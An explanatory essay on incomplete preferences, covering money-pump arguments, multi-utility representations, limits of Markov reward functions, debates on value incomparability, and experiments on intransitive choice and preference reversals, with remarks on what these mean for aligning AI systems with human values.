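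Suppose Ana can't rank staying (B) against moving (A), or against moving with an extra £100 a year (A+). She has accepted A+. Her old employer offers to take her back, and since she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she may agree. Then the new employer offers the job again without the extra £100. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may agree to that too. She now has A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

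Unlike the candidate, Ana could have declined each trade without acting against her preferences. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses A after giving up A+ for B, so the pump fails.

Thornley proves that the policy can never force her to take something she likes less if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose that, after turning down A+, she had to choose between A and a still worse option, D. The policy would forbid A and leave her with D. But by transitivity D would also be worse than A+, so both options would be worse than A+, and with foresight she wouldn't have given it up.

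Ana's policy depends on options that are no longer available, so it violates Gustafsson's principle. That objection seems weak in her case. The candidate who resolves to refuse every offer can keep his resolution only by acting against a preference, while Ana uses the past only to choose between options that her preferences don't decide between. It is hard to see why that would be irrational.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), replaces the policy with Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing whole plans. At each point the agent picks any plan it finds acceptable that was not previously worse than another acceptable plan. He proves that this prevents sure losses even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. The proofs don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

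Both writers are responding to researchers who have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because any other system would accept trades that leave it worse off for certain. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for this and found none with that conclusion. The complete class theorem comes close, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Adam Bales goes further. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, he denies that AI systems must avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility would let us predict its behaviour.

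### Does the gap survive?

John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. His example was an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy, and so never trades. He retracted this in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he and David Lorell argue that such an agent could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to a more complete ranking.

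A coin toss shows how this could happen. Let B+ be staying with a small bonus, and suppose Ana can't rank it against A either. On heads she will hold A and can swap it for B+. On tails she will hold B and can swap it for A+. If she refuses to swap things she can't rank, she has an even chance of A or B. If she always swaps, she has an even chance of A+ or B+, which looks plainly better. But whichever way the coin lands, the option she can swap for is no better than the one she holds.

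Whether Ana ought to swap depends on whether she should compare her overall chances or the results of each toss separately. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine principles on each side. If she should compare overall chances, she should decide beforehand to swap both ways. To an observer, she would then act just like someone who ranks A and B equally and takes every bonus.

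The replies to the pump may have a similar effect. Once Ana has given up A+ for B, her policy makes her refuse A every time, as if she preferred B to it. Over many choices, she might come to act as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and answers with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it walks towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will eat, but it could just as easily have set out for the water. He also proves that the agent's preferences don't become any more complete if no new options appear, and that the effect has a fixed upper limit if new options do appear. A reader replied in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this only moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

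The reader is right that someone who met Ana after her first decision couldn't tell her policy from a preference. But if her values had been complete, staying would have been the only acceptable choice from the start, or else £100 would have changed her mind. The defence's weaker point is its assumption that she knows which trades are coming. If she doesn't, she may give up A+ for B, then lose B and find only A on offer. Thornley would blame that loss on her ignorance, not her preferences.

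Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, doubt that incompleteness prevents rational choice. They suggest that the arguments from small changes, such as adding a dollar to the egg, create a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete. If A, A+ and B are all available, Ana can reject A, because A+ ranks higher, and choose either A+ or B.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that the data used to align AI systems generally come from raters who must pick one of the alternatives and can't call them incomparable. A rater with a consistent but incomplete ranking may then pick differently on different days, and the paper points out that this can make a fully rational person look irrational. The complete ranking that developers fit to such answers is therefore partly a result of forcing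 raters to choose.

### Several utility functions for one person

Robert Aumann, who developed utility theory without completeness in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). Later versions replace the single utility function with a set of them, and the person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* derives such a set by dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms. The 2026 paper does something similar for quantum events, with a family of functions that is usually infinite.

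Suppose two functions, one dominated by Ana's career and one by her father's needs, describe her preferences:

| Option | Career function | Father function |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 3 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise | 1 | 1 |

The functions disagree about every pair, so she can't rank any two of the three options. But a coin toss between moving and staying has an expected utility of 1.5 on both functions, and the compromise has only 1. She must therefore prefer the toss to the compromise, although she doesn't prefer moving or staying to the compromise.

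Many people would find it absurd to prefer one lottery to another without preferring any outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. Lederman studies a principle that forbids this, called Negative Dominance. He shows that it conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. He keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent.

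In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a version of the principle to argue against incompleteness. They combine it with the weak principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With some modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness.

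This is a more serious challenge than the money pump, because Ana can't avoid it by adopting a policy about trades. But it concerns whether one outcome is better than another, morally or for a person, not whether anyone has ranked them. Even if Tarsney and colleagues are right that one option is always better or the two are equal, Ana could still have no preference. If she wants to rank gambles sensibly before she has a preference, she has to give up either independence or Negative Dominance, and both are hard to give up.

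### Why a reward function can express less

Someone whose utility function scores a whole life as a unit may not have a reward function, which has to add up scores for single steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such scores, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when it holds for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The person must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, so that her utility function has the form

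u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a step, h is everything that follows it, r(t) is the step's score, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts what follows. Putting the same step before two futures can therefore shrink or remove the difference between them, but never reverse it.

Promises cause exactly this kind of reversal. Suppose that, if Ana had never promised anything, she would rather hire carers for her father than look after him herself. Having promised never to leave him to strangers, she would rather look after him. Let the first step be either making the promise or saying nothing, and let the second be hiring carers or caring for him. After the promise, the two futures have these utilities:

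- Hire carers: r(promise) + γ(promise)u(hire)
- Care for him: r(promise) + γ(promise)u(care)

The score for promising is the same in both, and γ can't be negative, so Ana can prefer caring only if u(care) is higher than u(hire). But if she has said nothing, the same reasoning requires u(hire) to be higher, so no choice of scores satisfies both requirements. A utility function over whole histories can represent both preferences by giving a low number to promising and then hiring carers.

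The remedy is to include the promise in the description of her situation, so that hiring carers after a promise counts as a different step from hiring them without one. In principle this always works. Bowling and colleagues point out that anyone who satisfies the four axioms has a reward that depends on the full history, namely the change in utility that each new step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

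In this formula, h is everything that happened before t, so computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt that it is reasonable for a system to learn such rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

Abel and colleagues found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, which can be any of the four. Its state is only its position and doesn't include which way it has been going, so no Markov reward makes the four constant directions better than every other way of moving.

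Their smallest example has two rooms and two buttons, where the robot should press a different button in each room. Suppose "left here, right there" and "right here, left there" both get the highest total reward. Then the two buttons must earn the same reward within each room, so pressing left in both rooms also gets the highest total, even though the robot shouldn't do that.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues checked 200 random tasks for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so the exact shares matter little, but the study shows that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient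 method that finds a suitable reward function when there is one, but it requires knowing the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single function that works in all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further kinds of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, Ana might want to always be able to reach her father within an hour, even if she never has to.

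Risk causes trouble because the best choice can depend on what an agent has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first number.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for preferences that depend on the past. It keeps completeness and transitivity, but at each time the person ranks plans together with a variable carried forward from earlier steps. A promise could therefore affect the ranking for as long as that variable records it. Somebody still has to decide what the variable contains. If the designer of Ana's assistant records that she made a promise but not that her father later released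 her from it, the assistant will keep treating the promise as binding.

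## Whether different values can be compared on one scale

Even with a perfect record of Ana's promise, her assistant would still have to weigh the promise against the salary. People who doubt that anyone can do this make three different claims, often without distinguishing them. Pluralism is the claim that there are many values and that they don't reduce to one. Incommensurability is the claim that values share no unit of measurement. Incomparability is the claim that some pairs of options can't be ranked, even as equals, and it is the only one of the three that would make a ranking from better to worse incomplete.

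### From many values to no ranking

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. Chang (2013) recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. But the diagonal is longer than the side, so two things can lack a common unit and still be ranked.

Values can also be compared without sharing a unit. Ana's lexicographic ranking puts time with her father before any amount of money, so there is no rate of exchange between the two. The ranking is still complete, because it ranks every pair of options. She also needs no rate of exchange to prefer a job that both pays more and is closer to her father. So pluralism about values doesn't entail that they are incomparable.

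In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker thinks that one version of pluralism does entail that values can't be compared on one scale. Weak pluralists hold that several properties, such as pleasure and knowledge, make things good, but that goodness itself is a single quantity. Strong pluralists hold that there are several kinds of goodness. Tucker argues that a scale for two kinds would have to measure two qualities at once, which is as impossible as measuring heat and intelligence together. But a ranking requires less than a scale of measurement, as Ana's lexicographic ranking shows. Bernard Williams called the underlying assumption, that people can weigh two considerations only by means of a third, "utterly baseless". *Value Pluralism* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that quotes him, adds that he didn't explain how people do the weighing.

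Chang distinguishes weak incommensurability, where no single unit measures every value, from strong incommensurability, where no two values share a unit. The weak form is enough to undermine cost–benefit analysis, in which officials compare the lives a safety rule would save with the price of the equipment it requires. Even if the strong form held, officials might still be able to tell a good rule from a bad one.

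### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for incomparability starts from an example of Joseph Raz's, in which someone has to choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better to her. Suppose the law firm then offers another £500 a year. The legal career is now better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the musical one. The argument runs as follows:

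1. Suppose the two careers are equally good.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
3. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other, so law with the raise is better than music.
4. But law with the raise isn't better than music.
5. So the two careers aren't equally good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published one that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album is of this kind. Raz's version is about which career is better, so it needs a stronger fourth step. The woman can report that she doesn't prefer law with the raise, but she might be wrong that it isn't better. Philosophers have explained her reaction in four ways:

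| Explanation | What is true of the two careers |
|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better, and they aren't equally good |
| Parity (Chang) | Neither is better and they aren't equally good, but they are still comparable |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is neither true nor false that one is better |
| Ignorance (Regan) | One is better or they are exactly equal, but she doesn't know which |

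Raz also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of being capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This objection matters less if the question is whether one person's values form a ranking, since her conventions help shape her values. But her refusals alone wouldn't show that Raz is right about her, because she would also refuse if she ranked companionship above any sum.

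Chang thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics doubt this step, which resembles the argument that a heap of sand remains a heap no matter how many grains one removes.

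Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of preferences. One thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits them to prefer either. On this account, moving and staying could be on a par even though Ana has a complete ranking, because it could be reasonable to rank them either way.

John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, like "bald". If we keep the musical career fixed and line up possible legal careers from terrible to superb, music is clearly better at one end and law at the other. In the zone between, Raz would say it is false that either is better, while Broome says it is neither true nor false. Broome relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that music is better, but not false that law is better, then law is better. If Raz is right about the middle of the zone and the zone's upper edge is blurred, then at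 that edge it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. But the principle then implies that law is better there, so the edge isn't blurred. Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

Critics have found many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and without it, there can be both incomparability in the middle and vagueness at the edges. A simpler argument for Broome's view is that most people already accept that words like "better" are vague, so his view requires no new relation. Tucker replies that "better" guides action and therefore needs a single meaning, and he asks what the candidate meanings would be. For the two careers, different weights for income and music seem obvious candidates.

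Donald Regan holds that, of any two things specified well enough, one is better or they are precisely equal. Ignorance would also explain why a small raise in one career doesn't settle which of two careers is better. If two jars hold roughly the same number of beans, adding a bean to one won't show anybody which has more. But people can count beans, and nobody has a comparable procedure for careers. A woman who had spent ten years in each might still be unable to say which was better. This doesn't refute Regan, but it means he must accept that there is a fact about how the careers compare that even long experience may not reveal.

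Chris Kelly argues that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. If each value merits a certain degree of motivation, an ideal agent would feel exactly that degree, and would therefore be drawn more strongly to one option or equally to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that this may assume what Kelly needs to prove, since even an ideal agent might sometimes be unable to decide how the options compare.

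All four explanations account for the woman's reaction to the raise, so the small-improvement argument doesn't establish which is correct. It shows that she isn't treating the careers as equal, but not that they are incomparable.

### Berlin and the monists

Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values conflict. Justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy requires forgiving him, and a political ideology built around one value will sacrifice others. Chang reads him as saying that people can't fully realise all these values together. That is compatible with a complete ranking, since someone who can afford only one of two coats may know which she prefers. But Tucker quotes Berlin as also writing that where ultimate values are irreconcilable, "clear solutions cannot, in principle, be found". Berlin thought people could still decide such cases rationally, in light of their society's ideals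 and its overall pattern of life. Tucker objects that these are only the standards people happen to have, and that people would have to use them to compare their aims without comparing the values of those aims.

Monists, who believe in a single ultimate value, have tried to explain the same conflicts. Pluralists argue that people can reasonably regret a correct choice only if the rejected option offered a different kind of value. Thomas Hurka replies that someone who gives one person ten units of pleasure, rather than giving a second person five, can regret that the second person got none. But on the monist's theory only the total matters morally, so this regret isn't moral.

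Monists can also use diminishing returns to explain why no number of doughnuts seems as good as a great book. Each doughnut gives less pleasure than the last. James Griffin doubts that this explains every case, since a person may rank a certain amount of one thing above any amount of another, even if she never tires of the second.

A third kind of monist makes desire the common scale. On this view, baths, doughnuts and knowledge are valuable because somebody wants them, and her desires determine how they rank. This is close to the assumption that one preference ordering captures a person's values, but it doesn't guarantee such an ordering. Someone who wants a bath and a doughnut for what is distinctive about each may be unable to choose between them. A monist who excludes foolish or self-destructive desires has to explain what makes them bad, and the explanation may introduce a second value.

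### Whether choosing reveals a ranking

Choosing between careers does not show that a person had already ranked them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother. Whichever he did, an observer could say that he ranked it higher, but he could have made the same choice by tossing a coin.

Regan gives a better argument. He says that unless the pupil has an adequate reason for choosing one option, the decision is "something that happened to the agent rather than something she did". Raz replies that the pupil has good reasons for each option, and that people use their will to choose among reasonable options. Raz seems right that a deliberate choice doesn't require a reason to favour one option. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins acts deliberately, although she has no reason to prefer that tin.

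If the pupil had a ranking before he decided, there should be other evidence of it. He should have been able to say roughly what would have changed his mind, and his answer shouldn't have varied much from day to day. Evidence from after the decision is less useful, because choosing changes people. A woman who becomes a clarinettist practises for years and comes to care about things she would have ignored as a lawyer. If she later turns down a legal career with an extra £20,000, she has a ranking now, but she may have acquired it by becoming a musician.

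Elijah Millgram compares forming a ranking in this way to painting a picture that isn't a copy of anything, though the painter's experience can still correct her work. Chang thinks that people can create new reasons by an act of will when their existing reasons don't settle the matter, although Anders Herlitz points out that accounts like hers can expose people to money pumps. If Millgram or Chang is right, the clarinettist's scale is real but came from her deliberation and choices, so an observer could not have recovered it before she decided.

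### Ranking by unanimous agreement

A set of utility functions, like Ana's career and father functions, can represent a ranking with gaps. After Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had shown how to do without completeness, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a ranking of gambles that satisfies the other standard axioms corresponds to a set U of utility functions. Their theorem requires a technical condition on the possible prizes, which any finite list meets. The rule is unanimity:

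A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U

If all the functions give two options the same expected utility, the person is indifferent. If some functions favour A and others favour B, she has no ranking of the two. Suppose that two functions, one giving more importance to security and the other to music, describe the woman choosing a career:

| Option | Security function | Music function |
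|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 20 |
| Law with the raise | 62 | 21 |
| Music | 30 | 70 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, so she prefers law with the raise. The functions order music and each version of law differently, so she doesn't rank music against either version. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single function could produce it. A single function would have to give music the same number as both versions of law to avoid ranking it above or below either, but the two versions have different numbers.

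The functions don't determine which career she should choose, because combining them requires weights. Law with the raise beats music only if the security function gets more than about 60% of the weight. The sizes of the numbers can't show which weight is right, since multiplying the whole music column by ten would change none of her preferences but would raise that threshold to about 94%.

The set also doesn't settle which options are acceptable. Amartya Sen's rule of maximisation permits any option that no other option beats. Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits only options that rank first on at least one relevant consideration. In the earlier example, moving scored 3, the compromise 1 and staying 0 on Ana's career function, while her father function reversed the scores for moving and staying. Sen's rule permits all three options, but Levi's excludes the compromise because it isn't best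 on either function. Levi thought it unjustified to pick an option that does poorly on every consideration. But his rule would also exclude a compromise that scored 2.9 on both functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in effect points out.

Levi's rule would permit that better compromise if the set also included the average of the two functions, because the compromise scores 2.9 on that average and the other options score 1.5. Adding the average wouldn't change any of Ana's preferences, because whenever both functions rank one option above another, their average does too. So two sets of functions can represent the same preferences but permit different choices.

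The method also doesn't explain why the functions disagree. Raz could treat the functions as values with no rate of exchange between them, Broome as possible meanings of "better", and Regan as guesses at a ranking, one of which may be correct.

### Partial orderings in AI systems

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that AI systems need to represent such gaps, since forced choices can make a rational rater look irrational. In its model, a rater with competing utility functions combines them using whatever weights come to mind. With the two functions in the table, her choice between music and law with the raise could vary, but she would always choose law with the raise over law without it, because the weights don't affect that comparison. If a rater is inconsistent mainly about trade-offs, that is some evidence that she has competing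 values and isn't just careless.

The paper connects this to human control of AI through the example of a machine that has found a possible improvement and can make the change, drop it or let a person decide. If the machine treats the person as error-prone and is certain about what she wants, letting her decide is never its best choice, because she might reject the better option. If she can call options incomparable, a rational person no longer looks error-prone, and neither making the change nor dropping it is better than letting her decide.

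The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Making the change at once may be incomparable with letting the person decide, in which case the machine has no clear reason to wait. Representing incomplete preferences also isn't the only way to keep people in control, because a machine that is uncertain about what the person wants may let her decide even when her answers look erratic. The model needs a rule for incomparable cases, and it assumes that the person keeps the existing option unless the new one is better.

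The paper also reports a simulation in which a program learned a person's two functions from 100 choices among 60 options. The simulated person could select more than one option at a time, and the program recovered her functions except for changes that preserve their order. But its designers had given it the number of functions and the rule she used to choose, which nobody knows for a real person.

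Raters do give neutral answers when they can. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project that trained an image generator on 37,710 comparisons of pictures of public spaces, using criteria such as safety and comfort. In later tests, people favoured the trained model more often than the original, but neutral answers remained common. Mushkani suggests that these answers may reflect balanced trade-offs, ambiguity, or too little information in the picture. A neutral option would therefore stop developers from forcing a ranking, but it wouldn't show them why a rater didn't have one.

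In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) accepts that partial orderings are an improvement but argues that they only postpone Berlin's problem. To act, a system still has to choose among the options that no other option beats. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the common scale that Berlin denied. It can pick arbitrarily, which Spizzirri regards as giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which he thinks is impractical.

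Spizzirri is right that a partial ordering doesn't select an option, but picking one arbitrarily isn't always a failure. If there is no correct weighting, as he takes Berlin to show, the system can't be faulted for missing it. The ordering still rules out options that are worse by every value, such as the legal career without the raise.

His point about asking people is stronger, because the more values there are, the fewer pairs of options they all rank the same way. If each value ranked options independently and at random, two values would agree on half of all pairs, five on one pair in 16, and ten on one in 512. Real values overlap more than this, but a system that represented many of them might still have to ask about most decisions. Its developers would then be tempted to add a rule for breaking ties. An assistant that always broke ties in favour of the higher salary would in effect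 let money decide every hard case for every user.

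## What experiments show about people's preferences

When an assistant asks people to settle its hard cases, they may form their answers only when asked. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people's choices fit a ranking they already had, mostly by offering them small gambles.

### Choices that go in a circle

Early experiments looked for circular preferences and found no significant ones. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for conditions that would produce them. He started from a rule that a sensible employer might use. She cares more about intelligence than experience, but she knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two scores differ by three points or less, she hires the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates score 118, 121 and 124 and have six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the first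 to the second and the second to the third, but she prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by six points.

To see whether people use such a rule, Tversky made up five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before and won slightly more often, ending with $4.00 at 11 in 24. Each gamble's card showed the odds as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Eighteen Harvard students came to a first session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices suggested that they used the rule. Over five weeks, each of them compared every pair 20 times. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it in more than half of those comparisons.

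Six of the eight had circular preferences by this definition, and Tversky's test ruled out chance for five of them. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series at least 75% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. Another said he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close together and the better odds when they were far apart. He didn't think this could make his choices circular, but he wasn't sure.

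In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants described by scores for intellect, emotional stability and social ease. Tversky again selected the students who seemed to use the rule, 15 out of 36. About 31% of their choices among three applicants were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from consistent preferences with some random variation. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few denied it and asked to see the records.

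Tversky picked both the people and the gambles to produce circular preferences, and he didn't claim that people's preferences are circular in general. The choice of gambles mattered a good deal. When he tried them on 36 other students in a single session, 13 showed the pattern, but only six did when he doubled the differences in the odds.

### Several rankings instead of a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), doubt that even Tversky's selected students had circular preferences. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. As a result, two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre.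 Her ranking is consistent on each day, but Tversky's definition would make her preferences circular.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether each person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with a possibly different one in force on each occasion. Write P(x,y) for the share of occasions on which someone chooses x over y. When people must always pick one of two options, and there are no more than five options in all, such a mixture is possible exactly when every three options satisfy

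P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Whenever x beats y and y beats z, x must also beat z. The first two happen together at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1 of the time, so P(x,z) must be at least that large. The adviser's figures for P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z) are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. She passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 is exactly 1/3.

Tversky's first student chose the first gamble over the fourth 45% of the time, the fourth over the fifth 85% of the time, and the first over the fifth 15% of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which is over the limit. But he made only 20 choices for each pair, so he could have exceeded the limit by chance even if his true rates were within it. Across all his choices, Regenwetter and colleagues put the probability of a deviation that large at 34%. Only one of the eight students exceeded the limits by more than chance could plausibly explain.

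They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't preselected, using three sets of gambles: Tversky's with updated payoffs, a second set for cash, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. One student broke the limits significantly on both cash sets, and nobody did on the prizes. With 54 tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or three false positives would be normal.

They concede that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit the data. Birnbaum (2010) tested Tversky's proposed rule in a different way and also found that few people's choices were compatible with it. The question remains open, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of explanation for the violations. But there is little evidence of stable circular preferences, considering how hard researchers have tried to produce them.

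This supports transitivity more than it supports the idea of a single ordering, because Regenwetter and colleagues preserve transitivity by allowing a person to have many orderings. We can recover a single ordering for the adviser by describing her options differently, since she always prefers the shorter walk. Nobody has found a similar description for students who choose differently between the same two gambles from one week to the next.

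### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Other inconsistencies depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose between the bets in each pair, and later put a price on every bet separately. Someone who uses the same ranking both times should put the higher price on the bet she chose.

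| Experiment | People | Price they gave | Chose safe, priced risky higher | Chose risky, priced safe higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Second | 66, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Third | 14, real bets | Lowest selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. They also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

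Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true preference but sometimes makes mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of rates fitted the answers. The model came closest if people truly preferred each bet half the time, but then the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, and they weren't.

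Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, which almost always pays out, but it inflates the price of the risky one. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the odds and the prizes directly, so the prize has less influence. One student defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that the bet would win only 7 times in 36, he admitted that he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

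To get people's considered opinions, the experimenter ran the third experiment with one person at a time, asked every question three times, reminded people of their earlier answers and paid them their winnings. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student who chose the safe bet all three times, but finally priced it at 400 points and the risky bet at 550. Someone trading with him on those answers could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one and buy that back for 400, leaving him with 150 fewer points.

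Six of the 11 people changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter then described this kind of money pump to the other five. Three of them changed an answer, and two refused. The nine who changed their answers evidently thought they should be consistent.

Economists were suspicious of psychologists' findings of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted through every change Grether and Plott made to the method. The reversals also seemed to become more common when money was at stake, although later researchers have questioned that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found reversals among experienced gamblers playing for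 real money in a Las Vegas casino.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most reversals to overpricing of bets with a small chance of a large prize, not to circular preferences. The results therefore don't show that people aren't optimising anything even in the simplest choices, which is what Grether and Plott thought they suggested at face value. People might have a ranking that their choices reveal but their prices measure badly. Defending this view requires a reason to trust choices over prices, though, and the reversals don't provide one.

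Experience helps reduce preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, and according to Collins and James, they reduced the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went both ways about equally often, as random mistakes would. This is the best evidence that people have a stable ordering underneath the errors. But someone who prices the same sort of bet many times and sees the results may be learning how to price bets rather than discovering what she already wanted.

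### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that consistent answers don't show that a person had a preference before the first question. In one experiment, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. They said whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly all the students, whatever their number, offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

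If one student's number leads her to offer $50 for the keyboard and $30 for the trackball, and another's leads him to offer $20 and $12, both can stick to their figures without contradicting themselves. An economist could draw an orderly demand curve from what each buys as prices change, but the height of the curve would come from a government record number. Tests of consistency only compare a person's answers with one another, so they can't show whether the first answer expressed an existing preference or created one.

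Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves may not reveal consumers' true preferences in any sense that matters for judging policies. They also report that the effect isn't a reasonable response to information and doesn't fade as people gain experience with a product. Their later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, describes people who had no settled view on whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

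The students' numbers changed the exchange rate between products and money, but not the order of the two products. This is what one would expect if the students had incomplete preferences, ranking the keyboard above the trackball but having no settled ranking of the keyboard against $30. When asked for a price, they had to settle on one, and the number they had just written down was easy to draw on.

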